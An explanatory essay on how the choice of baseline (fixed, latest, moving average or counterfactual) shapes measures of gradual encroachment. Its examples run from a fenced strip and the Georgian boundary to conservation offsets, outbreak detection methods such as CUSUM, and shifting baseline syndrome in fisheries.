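# Fixed and drifting reference points for measuring cumulative encroachment

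## What a reference point does in a measure of encroachment

A reference point, or baseline, is the state that someone compares the present with to measure change. The choice of baseline matters most when change comes in small steps. A long series of small losses can remove most of what a boundary protects, even though each loss looks minor compared with the state just before it. Whether anyone objects depends a good deal on which earlier state they compare the present with.

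Suppose a protected strip of land is 100 metres wide. A fence marks its edge, and a rule lets the neighbour move the fence inward by up to one metre at a time. The neighbour moves it one metre every spring. Each summer an inspector measures from the previous year's post holes, finds that the fence has moved one metre, and approves it. After sixty years the strip is 40 metres wide and has passed every inspection. An inspector measuring from the original survey map would also have measured correctly, but would have found a loss of 60 metres.

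Fences of roughly this kind exist in Georgia. Euronews (2018) reported that in the decade after the Russo-Georgian war of 2008, Russian troops or their local allies strengthened the boundaries of the country's two breakaway provinces or moved them deeper into Georgia. Kestutis Jankauskas, head of the European Union's monitoring mission, explained in The New York Times' *In Russia's 'Frozen Zone,' a Creeping Border With Georgia* (2016) that nobody had ever agreed on the line around South Ossetia and that its location depends on the map. Russia was using one that the Soviet general staff drew in the 1980s. Without an agreed original line, two parties can agree on where every post stands today and still disagree about how far the fence has moved. Georgian intelligence now estimates that Russian building and reinforcing of boundary infrastructure rose by 26% in 2025, according to The Insider's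 *Georgian intelligence accuses Russia of preparing to annex occupied Abkhazia* (2026). That figure measures the pace of the work, not how much land lies behind the fences.

### Boundaries and encroachment in general

"Boundary" has a wide sense here. It covers any limit around something that others should not take, damage or enter without consent: the edge of a plot, the extent and condition of an ecosystem, the reach of a legal right. A tenant's right to a hearing before eviction shrinks when a legislature exempts one kind of tenancy, and shrinks again with the next exemption, though nobody touches a post. Encroachment is a loss inside the boundary, or an inward shift of the boundary itself, without the consent of whoever holds it. (An ecosystem cannot consent to anything, so a law or a public agreement has to stand in.)

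Philosophers draw the same kind of line around a person. Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, pictured a line that encloses an area "in moral space" around each individual. John Locke based its position on natural rights, though others would place it on different grounds. Nozick then asked whether other people must stay out or may cross if they compensate the person inside. Consent, in his phrase, "opens the border for crossings". The standard illustration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* also uses, is a boxer who, by agreeing to fight, waives the right everyone has not to be hit on the nose. An essay carried by the LessWrong Curated Podcast (2022) starts from the boundaries of living systems generally, not only humans, and treats them as a concept missing from the axioms of game theory and bargaining theory.

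Consent to one encroachment doesn't extend to larger ones, which is easy to forget when the steps are small. A landowner who accepts the loss of one metre has not accepted the loss of sixty. If the owner sells ten metres of the strip, the reference line moves by ten metres, and later encroachment should be measured from there. But if the owner only fails to protest for ten years, the parties can reasonably dispute whether the line has moved at all.

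### The four parts of a measure

Any measure of encroachment that ends in a verdict has four parts. The state *s* is what the inspector records now, here the position of the fence. The reference point *r* is the position the inspector compares it with. The distance *d* is the method that turns the two positions into one number, and the allowance *a* is the largest number the rule allows. The fence passes inspection when *d*(*s*, *r*) ≤ *a*.

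Someone has to choose each part, and the choices are largely independent. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar split for AI agents that damage their surroundings while doing a task. It builds a penalty from a baseline state and a separately chosen measure of deviation. Where the fence rule has an allowance, the paper has a weight on the penalty.

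The choice of state determines what can count as a loss. If the inspector records only the fence, the neighbour's weedkiller can drift across and ruin the strip without any encroachment appearing in the file. The result also depends on the area inspected. *Importance of Baseline Specification in Evaluating Conservation Interventions* (Bull, Gordon and colleagues, 2014) cites European schemes that pay farmers for environmental work, where wildlife may increase on individual farms while the change across the region is negligible.

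The choice of distance measure can also be flawed, though less obviously. A measure that registers only whether the fence has moved gives the same reading for one metre and for sixty. A measure in metres counts every metre equally, although the last ten may contain the only pond. A rule against encroachment presumably would not count an outward move of the fence, which benefits the strip, as a deviation, but a rule meant to keep the landscape as it was might well do so.

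The allowance alone determines very little about how strict a rule is, because its effect depends on the reference point. A limit of one metre from last year's line permits another metre every year until the strip is gone, whereas the same limit measured from the original survey line permits only one metre in total. A negotiator who concentrates on the number and leaves the reference point to the drafting committee may therefore be focusing on the wrong clause.

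### Four kinds of reference point

Sources define "baseline" differently. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, defines it in *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages* as "the state against which change is measured", which fits nearly anything. The UN Environment Programme's entry, *Baseline/reference*, opens with the same words and then applies "baseline scenarios" to constructed futures in which governments adopt no further climate policy. Bull and colleagues reserve "baseline" for a known state at a fixed point in history, call an estimate of what would have happened otherwise a "counterfactual", and use "reference frame" for both. Two people can therefore agree to "use a baseline" and mean different things, so it is safer to ask what question the comparison has to answer.

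| Kind of reference point | In the fence example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed past state | The line on the original survey | How much has changed since then? |
| Latest state | Last year's line | How fast is it changing now? |
| Moving average | The average line over the past ten years | How does the present differ from the recent norm? |
| Counterfactual | The line that would exist if the neighbour had left the fence alone | How much of the change did the neighbour cause? |

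A fixed reference point stays at a stated past state or date until someone openly replaces it. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, for example, set its emission cuts relative to 1990 levels. The choice of date affects how much loss is counted. Bull and colleagues describe the Aral Sea, where 74% of the area has turned from salt lake into semi-arid scrubland over recent decades. A restoration plan that starts from 2000 would accept much of the loss that a plan starting from 1960 would try to reverse. Moreover, setting a date may not settle how much is protected. Maron, Brownlie and colleagues (2018), in *The many meanings of no net loss in environmental policy*, contrast a pledge of zero net deforestation by 2020 with a pledge to keep 100,000 hectares of forest. The amount of forest protected by the first pledge is unknown until 2020, because clearing can continue until then.

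The latest state and the moving average are both drifting reference points because they change with the thing being measured, though the average changes more slowly and smooths out odd years. Drift can be deliberate and sensible, as it is in climate "normals", which are thirty-year averages of weather records. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) used to define normals over separate blocks, 1931 to 1960, then 1961 to 1990. In 2015 its congress switched to the most recent thirty years ending in a year that ends in zero, so the normal now moves forward every decade. WMO (2021), a circular letter, explains that in a changing climate, a normal that stays fixed for thirty years is unlikely to guide most users well. Someone sizing a storm drain, for example, wants to know what rain to expect now. But the WMO also kept 1961 to 1990 as its standard period for assessing long-term climate change,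 because a reference that warms along with the climate would hide part of the warming. It therefore uses a different reference point for each purpose and labels both with their dates.

It is a mistake to use a drifting reference point for a question that needs a fixed one. Some rules, such as the fence rule, build in this mistake. People can also make it without deciding to, because they tend to take the conditions they first remember as normal, which the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly called "shifting baseline syndrome".

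### Separating one party's share

A counterfactual baseline is an estimate of the state that would exist now had some agent or activity not intervened. Suppose the strip lies between the fence and a river, and is now 65 metres wide. The fence has moved in by 20 metres and the river has eroded another 15. Measured against the original survey, the loss is 35 metres. Measured against the strip as it would be with the erosion but without the neighbour's moves, the loss is 20 metres, which is the figure to use if the question is what the neighbour owes. Even this simple calculation involves a guess about what caused the erosion. If the neighbour's drainage ditch sped it up, the neighbour is also responsible for part of the 15 metres, and that part has to be estimated because maps don't show it.

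Nozick encountered the same question. He defined full compensation as whatever leaves the victim no worse off than if the act had not happened. He then asked whether the baseline for a victim whose position was already getting worse is "where he was heading or where he was then", but set the question aside. Conservation policymakers have had to answer it, because developers who clear habitat must often pay for an "offset", work elsewhere that makes up for the damage, and somebody has to calculate how much is due.

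In *437. Environmental offsets 5. Setting the baseline* (Pannell Discussions, 2025), the economist David Pannell explains how to calculate the damage from clearing a site. If a developer clears it in 2025, the damage up to 2045 is the gap between the cleared site and the condition the vegetation would otherwise have had. If weeds and disease would have degraded the vegetation anyway, the gap is smaller and the developer has less to offset. The developer therefore gains by forecasting a steep decline. Pannell suggests a ceiling on the rate of decline a developer may assume, perhaps based on an uncleared site in the same region. He also cites earlier research by Maron and others, which found that Australian schemes often accepted unrealistically steep rates.

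In a grassland already in decline, the same offset programme may fail when measured against a fixed baseline and pass when measured against a counterfactual of no development. Bull and colleagues used two models, a general one and a simulation of grassland around Melbourne, to examine when offsets achieve "no net loss" of biodiversity. With a fixed baseline, offsets were less likely to succeed where biodiversity was already declining than where it was stable or rising. With a counterfactual of no development, they could succeed only where it was declining. Bull and colleagues call the choice "ultimately a value judgment", though they add that counterfactuals are more uncertain because they require a forecast as well as a measurement. Defenders of fixed baselines consider that uncertainty decisive, but a court cannot tell from a precise measurement of change who caused it.

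### A limit on each step and a limit on the total

Suppose one rule forbids the neighbour from moving the fence more than one metre from its current position, and another forbids the fence from ever standing more than ten metres inside the original line. Neither rule implies the other. A neighbour who takes a metre every spring never breaks the first rule but breaks the second in the eleventh year. Taking nine metres overnight, starting from the original line, breaks only the first.

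A limit on each step gives the owner time to notice and object, gives animals time to move, and keeps any single mistake small. It gives less time than it appears to if it doesn't also restrict how often the neighbour may act, because a neighbour limited to a metre at a time could still move the fence every hour. A limit on the total protects the strip itself, but it needs more upkeep. An inspector can enforce the step limit with only the fence and last year's post holes, while enforcing the total requires somebody to keep the survey, be able to read it, and have the standing to insist on it decades later. That is probably one reason step limits are so common.

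A similar confusion occurs in environmental policy. Maron and colleagues found governments using "no net loss" both for broad goals, such as halting the decline of a country's biodiversity whatever its cause, and for narrow ones, such as making up for the damage from a particular project. A fixed reference suits the broad goal because it sets a minimum for the total. A counterfactual suits the narrow one, but it takes the background decline as given, so every project can meet its own target while the total keeps falling. Maron and colleagues suspect that most members of the public understand the phrase as a promise about the total.

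One difficulty with a limit on the total is that somebody has to be refused. If the first owner of the neighbouring farm uses up all ten metres, the next owner may ask for one more, and the answer must be no, even though the request is no larger than any earlier one. That refusal will look arbitrary to anyone who considers only where the fence stands now, and only the old survey can justify it.

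## Calculating cumulative encroachment under different reference points

Under the rule that lets the neighbour move the fence up to one metre from last year's line, the neighbour can take 36 metres of the 100-metre strip in 40 yearly moves of 0.9 metres without a violation. If the rule instead allows five metres in total from the surveyed line, the fence is 4.5 metres inside that line after five years, and the sixth move breaks the rule by taking it to 5.4 metres.

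### Limits on each step

Let *s*₀ be the original state and *s*ₙ the state after *n* steps. A per-step rule requires *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₋₁) ≤ *a* for every step *i*. If all the steps go in the same direction, they can add up to *n* × *a* without a violation, and the rule doesn't limit *n*. With one move a year, *n* is the number of years, so the rule limits only the rate of encroachment. A rule with a fixed reference point requires *d*(*s*ₙ, *s*₀) ≤ *a* however many steps there are.

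Many rules state the allowance as a percentage. If each step removes a share *p* of what remains, the share left after *n* steps is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Ten permitted losses of 10% leave 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and more than half has gone by the seventh. A 10% limit measured from the original width would allow only the first loss. The first loss takes ten metres from the strip and the tenth takes only 3.9, so a neighbour can truthfully say that each request is smaller than the one before. Smaller steps don't help much if there are more of them, since a hundred losses of 1% leave about 37%. Drug regulators call a version of this compounding "bio-creep", where each new treatment may be slightly worse than the last one approved.

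### Net and summed encroachment

Net encroachment is the distance between the present state and the original one, *N* = *d*(*s*ₙ, *s*₀). Summed encroachment is the total length of all the steps:

*S* = *d*(*s*₁, *s*₀) + *d*(*s*₂, *s*₁) + … + *d*(*s*ₙ, *s*ₙ₋₁)

*S* can never be smaller than *N* because of the triangle inequality, the rule that travelling between two places by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. For two steps, it gives *d*(*s*₂, *s*₀) ≤ *d*(*s*₁, *s*₀) + *d*(*s*₂, *s*₁). Each further step, up to *n*, can be added by treating the earlier steps as a single journey and applying the inequality again. *S* and *N* are equal when the fence always moves in the same direction, as in the example.

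A cap on the sum of the moves therefore also limits the fence's distance from the surveyed line. If the moves add up to no more than five metres, the fence cannot be more than five metres from that line. The inspector can enforce this cap without the survey, using only a complete log of moves since the beginning, which is useful where the original map is missing or disputed. But if even one move goes unrecorded, the limit is no longer guaranteed, whereas a new measurement from the surveyed line would still reveal the move.

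The cap on the sum also counts moves that the neighbour later reverses. Suppose the neighbour shifts the fence in by one metre each summer to let a harvester pass and puts it back each autumn. The running total rises by two metres a year. It reaches five in the third summer, which the rule still allows, and six in the third autumn, so the neighbour breaks the rule by giving the land back. Counting only inward moves avoids that absurd result, although the total would still reach five in the fifth summer and exceed the cap in the sixth. That may be right if each passage crushes the nests of ground-breeding birds, because putting the fence back does not restore the nests, but it seems harsh if the ground recovers by winter. Designers of AI agents face a similar choice when they add up penalties for side effects over many steps.

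Measurement errors also add up. Suppose each survey has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of ten centimetres. Two successive readings of an unmoved fence will then differ by about 11 centimetres on average. An inspector who adds up the sizes of these differences will record about five metres of movement after 45 inspections. A direct comparison with the original line includes the errors of only two surveys, however many years have passed.

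The argument also depends on how distance is measured. Suppose the inspector rounds every move down to whole metres. Forty moves of 0.9 metres then add up to zero, though a single measurement from the surveyed line would give 36 metres. Rounding down violates the triangle inequality, so a cap on the sum of the measured moves no longer limits the total encroachment. Any exemption for changes "too small to count" has this effect unless someone also checks the total.

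Some statistical measures have the same flaw in a less visible form, which matters in work on "concept drift", the change over time in the process that generates a stream of data. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of detection methods, lists several ways to measure how far two samples differ. Of these, the Hellinger distance and the Wasserstein metric satisfy the triangle inequality, but the Kullback-Leibler divergence does not. For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of one, the divergence is half the square of the difference between their averages. If the average moves by one unit in ten equal steps, each step measures 0.005 and the sum is 0.05, while the direct comparison gives 0.5. A cap of 0.1 on the sum would allow this change, even though the direct comparison is five times the cap.

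### The blind spot of a moving average

An average of recent positions may look like a sensible compromise between the original line and last year's. Suppose the inspector keeps a reference line and, after each inspection, shifts it a share *k* of the way towards the fence. Statisticians call the result an exponentially weighted moving average. If the inspector finds a gap *g* between fence and reference, the shift closes *kg* of it and leaves (1 − *k*)*g*. The neighbour's next move adds *v*. The gap at the next inspection is therefore:

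*g*ₙₑₓₜ = (1 − *k*)*g* + *v*

The gap stops growing when the reference moves as far each year as the fence does, which is when *kg* = *v*, or *g* = *v*/*k*. A gap that starts at zero grows towards this value but never exceeds it.

With *k* = 0.1 and an alarm at five metres, any steady speed below 0.5 metres a step never sets off the alarm. If a neighbour moves the fence 0.9 metres a year, the gap would level off at nine metres, so the alarm goes off on the eighth move. At 0.45 metres a year the gap levels off at 4.5 metres, so the neighbour can take 36 metres in 80 years without an alarm. Taking the same distance at 0.9 metres a year would need 40 years. In general, the alarm misses every steady speed below *k* times the alarm level, so a smaller *k* narrows the range of speeds it misses. At *k* = 0 the reference is fixed and steady movement at any speed eventually sets off the alarm. At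 *k* = 1 the reference is the latest state.

A plain average does no better. If the inspector measures from the fence's average position over the previous ten years, a fence moving at a steady rate will be ahead of that average by the distance it moves in 5.5 years. At 0.9 metres a year, that distance is 4.95 metres, just inside the limit.

Sudden losses trigger the alarm, but only for a while. If the neighbour takes 10 metres overnight and then stops, the inspector using *k* = 0.1 finds a gap of 10 metres, then 9, then 8.1. By the eighth inspection the gap is below 5 metres and the alarm stops, although the neighbour has returned none of the land.

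Public health offices have run into this problem when watching for disease outbreaks. The Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention distributes, includes a method called C1. In its standard form, C1 signals when today's count of patients with certain symptoms is more than three standard deviations above the average of the previous seven days. Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee (2008), in *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods*, tested it on simulated outbreaks. Among the largest outbreaks, C1 missed a greater share of the longer ones than of the shorter ones. If it failed to signal early, the outbreak's own cases entered the average and made the next day's count look more ordinary.

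Suppose cases rise by the same number every day for long enough to fill the seven-day window. Today's count then exceeds the window's average by four days' growth, while the window's standard deviation is about 2.16 days' growth. The ratio is 1.85 however steep the rise, so the method will not signal except through random fluctuations. A related method, C2, leaves a two-day gap between the window and today, which raises the ratio to about 2.8. Fricker and colleagues found that the gap removed much of the contamination in their simulations, where outbreaks lasted no more than 15 days.

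Other outbreak studies had similar results. In simulations, *Modeling emergency department visit patterns for infectious disease complaints* corrected each day's forecast with a moving average of recent errors. The correction did not improve detection, because it tended to underestimate outbreaks that lasted several days. In *Assessing the Early Aberration Reporting System's Ability*, Hagen, Fricker and colleagues used real records from local clinics during the 2009 influenza pandemic. They found that the version of EARS distributed by the federal agency performed poorly compared with one of the two variants a local health department had devised, and with a method that accumulates evidence over time.

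According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), detectors with small windows are better at finding sudden changes but may miss gradual ones, while those with large windows may miss rapid changes.

### Adding up deviations from a fixed target

The accumulating method that did better in the influenza study is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for inspecting manufactured goods. It compares each measurement with a target and keeps a running total of the excess. In its common form the total after the *n*th measurement is:

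*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + *y*ₙ − *T* − *c*)

Here *y*ₙ is the new measurement, *T* is the target and *c* is a slack that the inspector subtracts each time so that ordinary variation doesn't accumulate. The total starts at zero and cannot go below it. The inspector raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold *h*.

In the fence example, suppose the target is the surveyed line, the slack is half a metre and the threshold is four metres. The neighbour moves the fence 0.4 metres a year, too slowly for the moving average to detect. The first reading is smaller than the slack, so the total stays at zero. The next four readings add 0.3, 0.7, 1.1 and 1.5 metres, bringing the total to 3.6. The sixth adds 1.9 and sets off the alarm, with the fence 2.4 metres inside the line. A plain five-metre cap measured from the same line would allow six more moves.

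The CUSUM total is easy to confuse with summed encroachment, which adds the lengths of the moves. If a fence moves in by one metre and stays there, its summed encroachment remains one metre. CUSUM adds the displacement, less the slack, again at every inspection, so the same fence adds half a metre to the total each year and triggers the alarm in the eighth. The total therefore measures how much evidence of a lasting shift has built up, and is a poor measure of how much land is missing. Apart from noise, a permanent shift smaller than the slack never triggers the alarm, so the slack acts as an allowance.

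This accumulation lets CUSUM find shifts that no single reading reveals. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the average of a noisy signal rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations. The change isn't visible in the plotted data, but CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected it 60 observations after it happened. A threshold of 1 would have caught it sooner but would also have raised a false alarm at the 112th observation.

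Under fairly strict conditions, CUSUM handles this trade-off about as well as any method can. Xie and colleagues explain that a slightly modified CUSUM gives the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given rate of false alarms if the observations are independent and the analyst knows their distribution before and after an abrupt change. The delay still grows quickly as the shift gets smaller. When false alarms are rare, halving a shift in the average of a normal distribution roughly quadruples the delay.

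Factories can often apply CUSUM directly, because they control the process well enough to know what the target should be. The international standard *Control charts* (ISO, 2021) sets out procedures for doing so. Disease counts vary with the season and the day of the week, so a single fixed number makes a poor target. Fricker and colleagues instead forecast each day's count from recent data and applied CUSUM to the forecast errors. This reintroduced a sliding baseline, and its length greatly affected detection. They set every method to give one false signal per 100 days on average. In one scenario with medium-sized outbreaks, C1 and C2 caught about 25 to 35%, while CUSUM with a 56-day baseline caught nearly 80% of the longest ones. CUSUM with a seven-day baseline suffered the same contamination as C1, since adding up deviations helps little when the baseline follows the outbreak.

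### Noise around a fixed baseline

A fixed reference point removes the drift in the comparison, but whoever measures the present still has to tell a small real change from ordinary variation. Hong (2026) examined this problem in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, using four simulated robots whose sensors slowly went wrong.

Hong first trained a control program for each robot, then a separate "world model", a neural network that predicts the robot's next sensor readings from its present readings and its action. A rise in the prediction error may mean that the sensors or the surroundings have changed. Each test ran for up to 1,000 steps. The first 300 had no added error and gave the detectors a fixed baseline. Hong then added an error to the velocity readings. In one version the added error grew by a constant ε per step, and in the other it oscillated around zero with a peak of ε and a period of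 100 steps.

Three families of detectors monitored the prediction error. The first smoothed it and measured how many standard deviations it was above the baseline, the second looked for a rise in its variance, and the third checked whether it exceeded a high percentile of the baseline errors. When sensor error grew steadily, all three detected almost nothing below a certain ε and nearly everything slightly above it. For the first family, this threshold ranged from about 0.0003 to about 0.004, depending on its settings. A larger, more accurate world model barely changed the threshold, because the detector measured errors relative to their normal spread, and both shrank together.

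This threshold resembles the blind spot of a moving average, but it probably has a different cause. Hong's detectors had only 700 steps to register the change. In a longer test, an error that grows too slowly to be detected in that time would keep growing, and the baseline would not follow it. A longer test would not help with a moving average, because the gap has stopped growing.

None of the detectors found the oscillating error, even at the highest setting, ε = 0.5. The comparison with steady growth is uneven, because at the same ε the growing error ends about 700 times as large as the oscillating error's peak. Scale may not be the whole explanation, though, since a growing error at the lowest threshold of 0.0003 ends at only 0.21. Hong attributes the result to positive and negative deviations cancelling over each cycle, but this cannot fully account for it, because the detectors watched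 a squared error, which is positive whichever way the readings are wrong. Hong also reports detection rates near zero for all four robots, which is odd because the detectors for one of them, the two-legged Walker2d, fired in 12 to 44% of tests with almost no drift. A monitor that compares only the two end points would still find nothing after seven full cycles, when the net change in the sensor error is zero but the summed change is 28 times its peak.

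The one-legged robot, Hopper, often fell before any detector fired. At ε = 0.05, it fell an average of 25 steps after the error began, and no detector fired, because the detectors needed roughly 50 steps of changed data. Hopper was already unstable and fell in about half the tests even with almost no sensor error, so the result concerns falls that the error brought on sooner. The same problem can arise when setting an allowance for anything fragile. If the strip's only pond lies four metres inside the surveyed line, a five-metre cap will not protect it, however accurate the survey.

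In these experiments, CUSUM raised false alarms in more than 95% of tests without drift. Hong attributes this to prediction errors that vary over time even when nothing is wrong. Disease counts also vary this way, which is why Fricker and colleagues applied CUSUM to forecast errors.

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) found similar limits on a much larger scale in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*. They added artificial changes to a table of 137.5 million rows from the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, and compared successive batches with a fixed sample from before the changes. When the changes were strong, the best test detected about 80% of them, with false alarms in about 3% of cases. When the changes affected fewer than 0.6% of the records, neither that test nor the runner-up could reliably tell changed batches from unchanged ones. Another test raised an alarm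 on every batch, whether or not it had been changed. Pullu and colleagues traced this to columns that resembled identification numbers, combined with a difference in how they had sampled the reference and the current data. A fixed reference point therefore also needs a fixed method of measurement, because otherwise a change in the method will look like a change in what is being measured.

The table applies five rules to the fence.

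| Rule | Catches | Misses | Wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 m per step from last year's line | Any single move of more than 1 m | Forty moves of 0.9 m, or 36 m in total | A neighbour who puts the fence back by 2 m at once |
| At most 5 m from the surveyed line | The sixth move of 0.9 m | Moves in and back out between inspections; any harm done within the first 5 m | Land the owner has sold without updating the survey |
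| At most 5 m of summed movement | The sixth move of 0.9 m; repeated moves in and out | Unrecorded moves; moves that each round down to zero | Land given back; survey errors on a fence that never moved |
| Alarm at 5 m from a moving average with *k* = 0.1 | A sudden move of more than 5 m; steady movement faster than 0.5 m a step | Steady movement slower than 0.5 m a step; an old loss that the average has absorbed | A large agreed change, until the average catches up |
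| CUSUM from the surveyed line, with a slack of 0.5 m and a threshold of 4 m | A small shift that lasts, such as 1 m held for eight inspections | A lasting shift smaller than the slack; brief moves in and out | Natural variation, if the proper target itself changes over time |

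## Finding and correcting a reference point that has already shifted

A fixed reference point is useful only while somebody knows where it is. The fence has a survey map, but few fish stocks have a comparable record. People caught fish for centuries before anyone counted them, so anyone assessing a stock today has to start from the earliest figures available, which may have been recorded after most of the fish were gone.

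In a one-page 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the stock sizes and mix of species at the start of its careers as the baseline and measures later change from there. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks are smaller, and those smaller stocks become its baseline. Each generation may measure correctly and still accept a little more loss than the one before. Hobday (2012), in *Review of Shifting Baselines*, describes how managers of a species that has declined for hundreds of years take its numbers in recent decades as the reference point and miss most of the decline.

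Pauly also complained that fisheries science had no framework for using old accounts of abundance and treated them as anecdotes, whereas astronomers use ancient records of sunspots and comets. He gave the example of a colleague's grandfather, who in the 1920s was annoyed by bluefin tuna getting tangled in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden.

At least one official had noticed the pattern much earlier. *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept* (Alleway, Klein and colleagues, 2023) quotes H. C. Dannevig, Australia's superintendent of fisheries investigations, on whether fishers in 1903 thought Murray cod were becoming scarcer. Their opinions changed so steadily with age that Dannevig took the differences as evidence of the stock's trend.

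### Generational and personal amnesia

In the same year as Pauly's essay, Peter Kahn and Batya Friedman published interviews with 72 children in the first, third and fifth grades, all from a poor inner-city Black community in Houston. The children were sensitive to nature and to the harm pollution does. But many who understood what air pollution was did not think Houston had any, although the city's air was among the dirtiest in the United States. Kahn later proposed that children take the environment they grow up in as normal, and called this "environmental generational amnesia". The interviews can't prove that explanation, since a child of seven may not have learned to recognise smog.

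Ecologists distinguish two ways that people lose track of past conditions. In generational amnesia, younger people don't know about earlier conditions because nobody told them. In personal amnesia, people who lived through a change forget how things were and believe the past was like the present. Suppose the strip has shrunk from 100 metres to 70. A grandson who believes it was always 70 metres wide has generational amnesia. If his grandmother walked the full width as a girl but now remembers 75 metres, she has personal amnesia. Talking to her would correct his estimate by only 5 metres, and she would need the map to correct her own.

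By 2009 many ecologists cited shifting baseline syndrome, but few had tested it. Sarah Papworth and colleagues proposed two conditions for claiming to have found it. The ecosystem must have changed, and the changes people perceive must be consistent with the biological data. If both conditions hold and perceptions differ with age or experience, the cause may be generational amnesia. If people say the ecosystem was the same in the past as it is now, the cause may be personal amnesia.

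The second condition protects against false alarms, though it looks odd because the syndrome is itself a kind of error. If old people say that a bird has declined, young people say it hasn't, and the counts show no decline, then the old people are mistaken and the young people's reference point hasn't shifted.

Papworth and colleagues applied the test to three cases. Two concerned hunters' accounts of changes in their prey, and the evidence was only suggestive. The third compared people's accounts of local birds in Yorkshire with survey records, and the researchers considered only that evidence conclusive.

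### Gulf of California fishers and Key West photographs

The best-known survey was published in 2005, four years before that test. Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues interviewed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over sixty years. When asked what had once been abundant and was now depleted, the oldest generation gave lists of species five times as long as the youngest generation's, and lists of fishing sites four times as long. Old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs.

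Some of this gap would appear without any amnesia. A fisher of seventy has had fifty years to watch a species disappear, while one of twenty has had perhaps five. Longer careers also tend to produce better record catches. If a stock never changed and every day's catch were a random draw from the same distribution, a fisher with ten times as many days at sea would still hold the better record ten times out of eleven. This effect probably doesn't explain a 25-fold difference, but it means that the catches are evidence about the fish more than about anyone's memory. The stronger evidence of amnesia is that few young fishers realised that large species had ever been common, or that sites near the shore had been productive, although people who remembered both were still alive.

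*Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* avoids part of the difficulty by comparing fishers' reports of decline from a common starting date, 1970. Older fishers tended to report a greater decline than younger ones. Young fishers' answers about 1970 can only be hearsay, which is what a test of generational amnesia needs to measure.

Old photographs can provide evidence of real change that doesn't depend on memory. McClenachan (2009), in *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, measured 1,275 fish in pictures of charter boat catches at Key West, Florida. A professional photographer took the older pictures between 1956 and 1985, and McClenachan took the rest in 2007. The largest fish from each trip went up on a display board. The boards had stayed the same height, so McClenachan used them as a scale to measure each fish's length, then estimated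 its weight from standard formulas.

The average trophy weighed 19.9 kg in 1956 to 1960 and 2.3 kg in 2007, a fall of 88%. Most of the fall came from a change in species. Large groupers made up 66% of the trophies' weight in the late 1950s, whereas snappers made up 72% of the fish in 2007. Among the groups McClenachan compared, only sharks showed a real decline in size, from an average of 195 cm to 91 cm. Average length across all the trophies barely changed at first, from 91.7 cm in the late 1950s to 90.0 cm in 1965 to 1979, but the groupers' share of the weight halved over the same period, so measuring only length would have missed the first stage of the loss.

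McClenachan checked for several kinds of bias. Bans on catching two of the large groupers, which began in the 1990s, could have exaggerated the decline, but the decline remained when species with current restrictions were excluded. Season could also have distorted the comparison, because August trophies in the early photographs averaged 59 cm, compared with 99 cm for the rest of the year. Only 45 of the 410 fish from 2007 were caught in August, so the effect was probably small.

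Adjusted for inflation, a day's trip cost between $40 and $48 throughout the half-century, and from 1982 to 2006 neither the number of trips nor the number of passengers per trip changed significantly. McClenachan interprets this as a shifted baseline among recreational fishers. That may be right, but the photographs, though strong evidence of biological change, are rather weak evidence that fishers forgot how big the fish used to be. Nobody asked the passengers, and someone who knew the fish used to be bigger might still pay the same price for a day at sea.

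### Recent surveys and null results

Later researchers have tried to measure perception and real change together. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (Jones, Turvey and colleagues, 2020) reported evidence of the syndrome in the public's view of British birds. Lizzie Jones, the lead author, told Euronews (2020) that younger and less experienced people knew less about how abundant species had once been and were less likely to see a need to help species in national decline. If this holds generally, a shifted baseline reduces support for conservation as well as knowledge of the past.

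Macedo, Ziveri and colleagues (2025), in *Local knowledge and official landing data*, looked for the syndrome on Maio, an island in Cabo Verde. They interviewed 155 fishers and fish sellers and compared the answers with official landing records from 1995 to 2019. Grouper catches per trip fell in the records, as the interviewees had said. Among people aged 18 to 29, 23.5% said that fish had not declined, against 1.7% of those aged 50 or over. Macedo and colleagues present this contrast as evidence of the syndrome, but they interviewed only 21 young people, so the 23.5% represents four or five of them. The median best day's catch was 200 kg for the older group and 52 kg for the younger, but the older group's longer careers again explain an unknown part of that difference. The landing records are also limited evidence for dusky and island groupers, because they came from one beach in the south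 of the island and these species were caught mainly in the north.

*Shifting baseline syndrome in the fishing community of Barcelona* (Zelli, Legatelois et al., 2025) compared fishers' perceptions of six commercially important species with scientific stock assessments and found no significant discrepancy, and so no sign of the syndrome. *Fishers' knowledge detects ecological decay in the Mediterranean Sea* (2021) had reported the syndrome among novices elsewhere in the Mediterranean, along with perceived declines in sole, cuttlefish and mantis shrimp. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since fishing communities may differ in how much older fishers tell younger ones. Stock assessments don't measure losses before their first year, however, so the Barcelona fishers and scientists could agree because both had accepted the same late starting point, which was Pauly's original worry.

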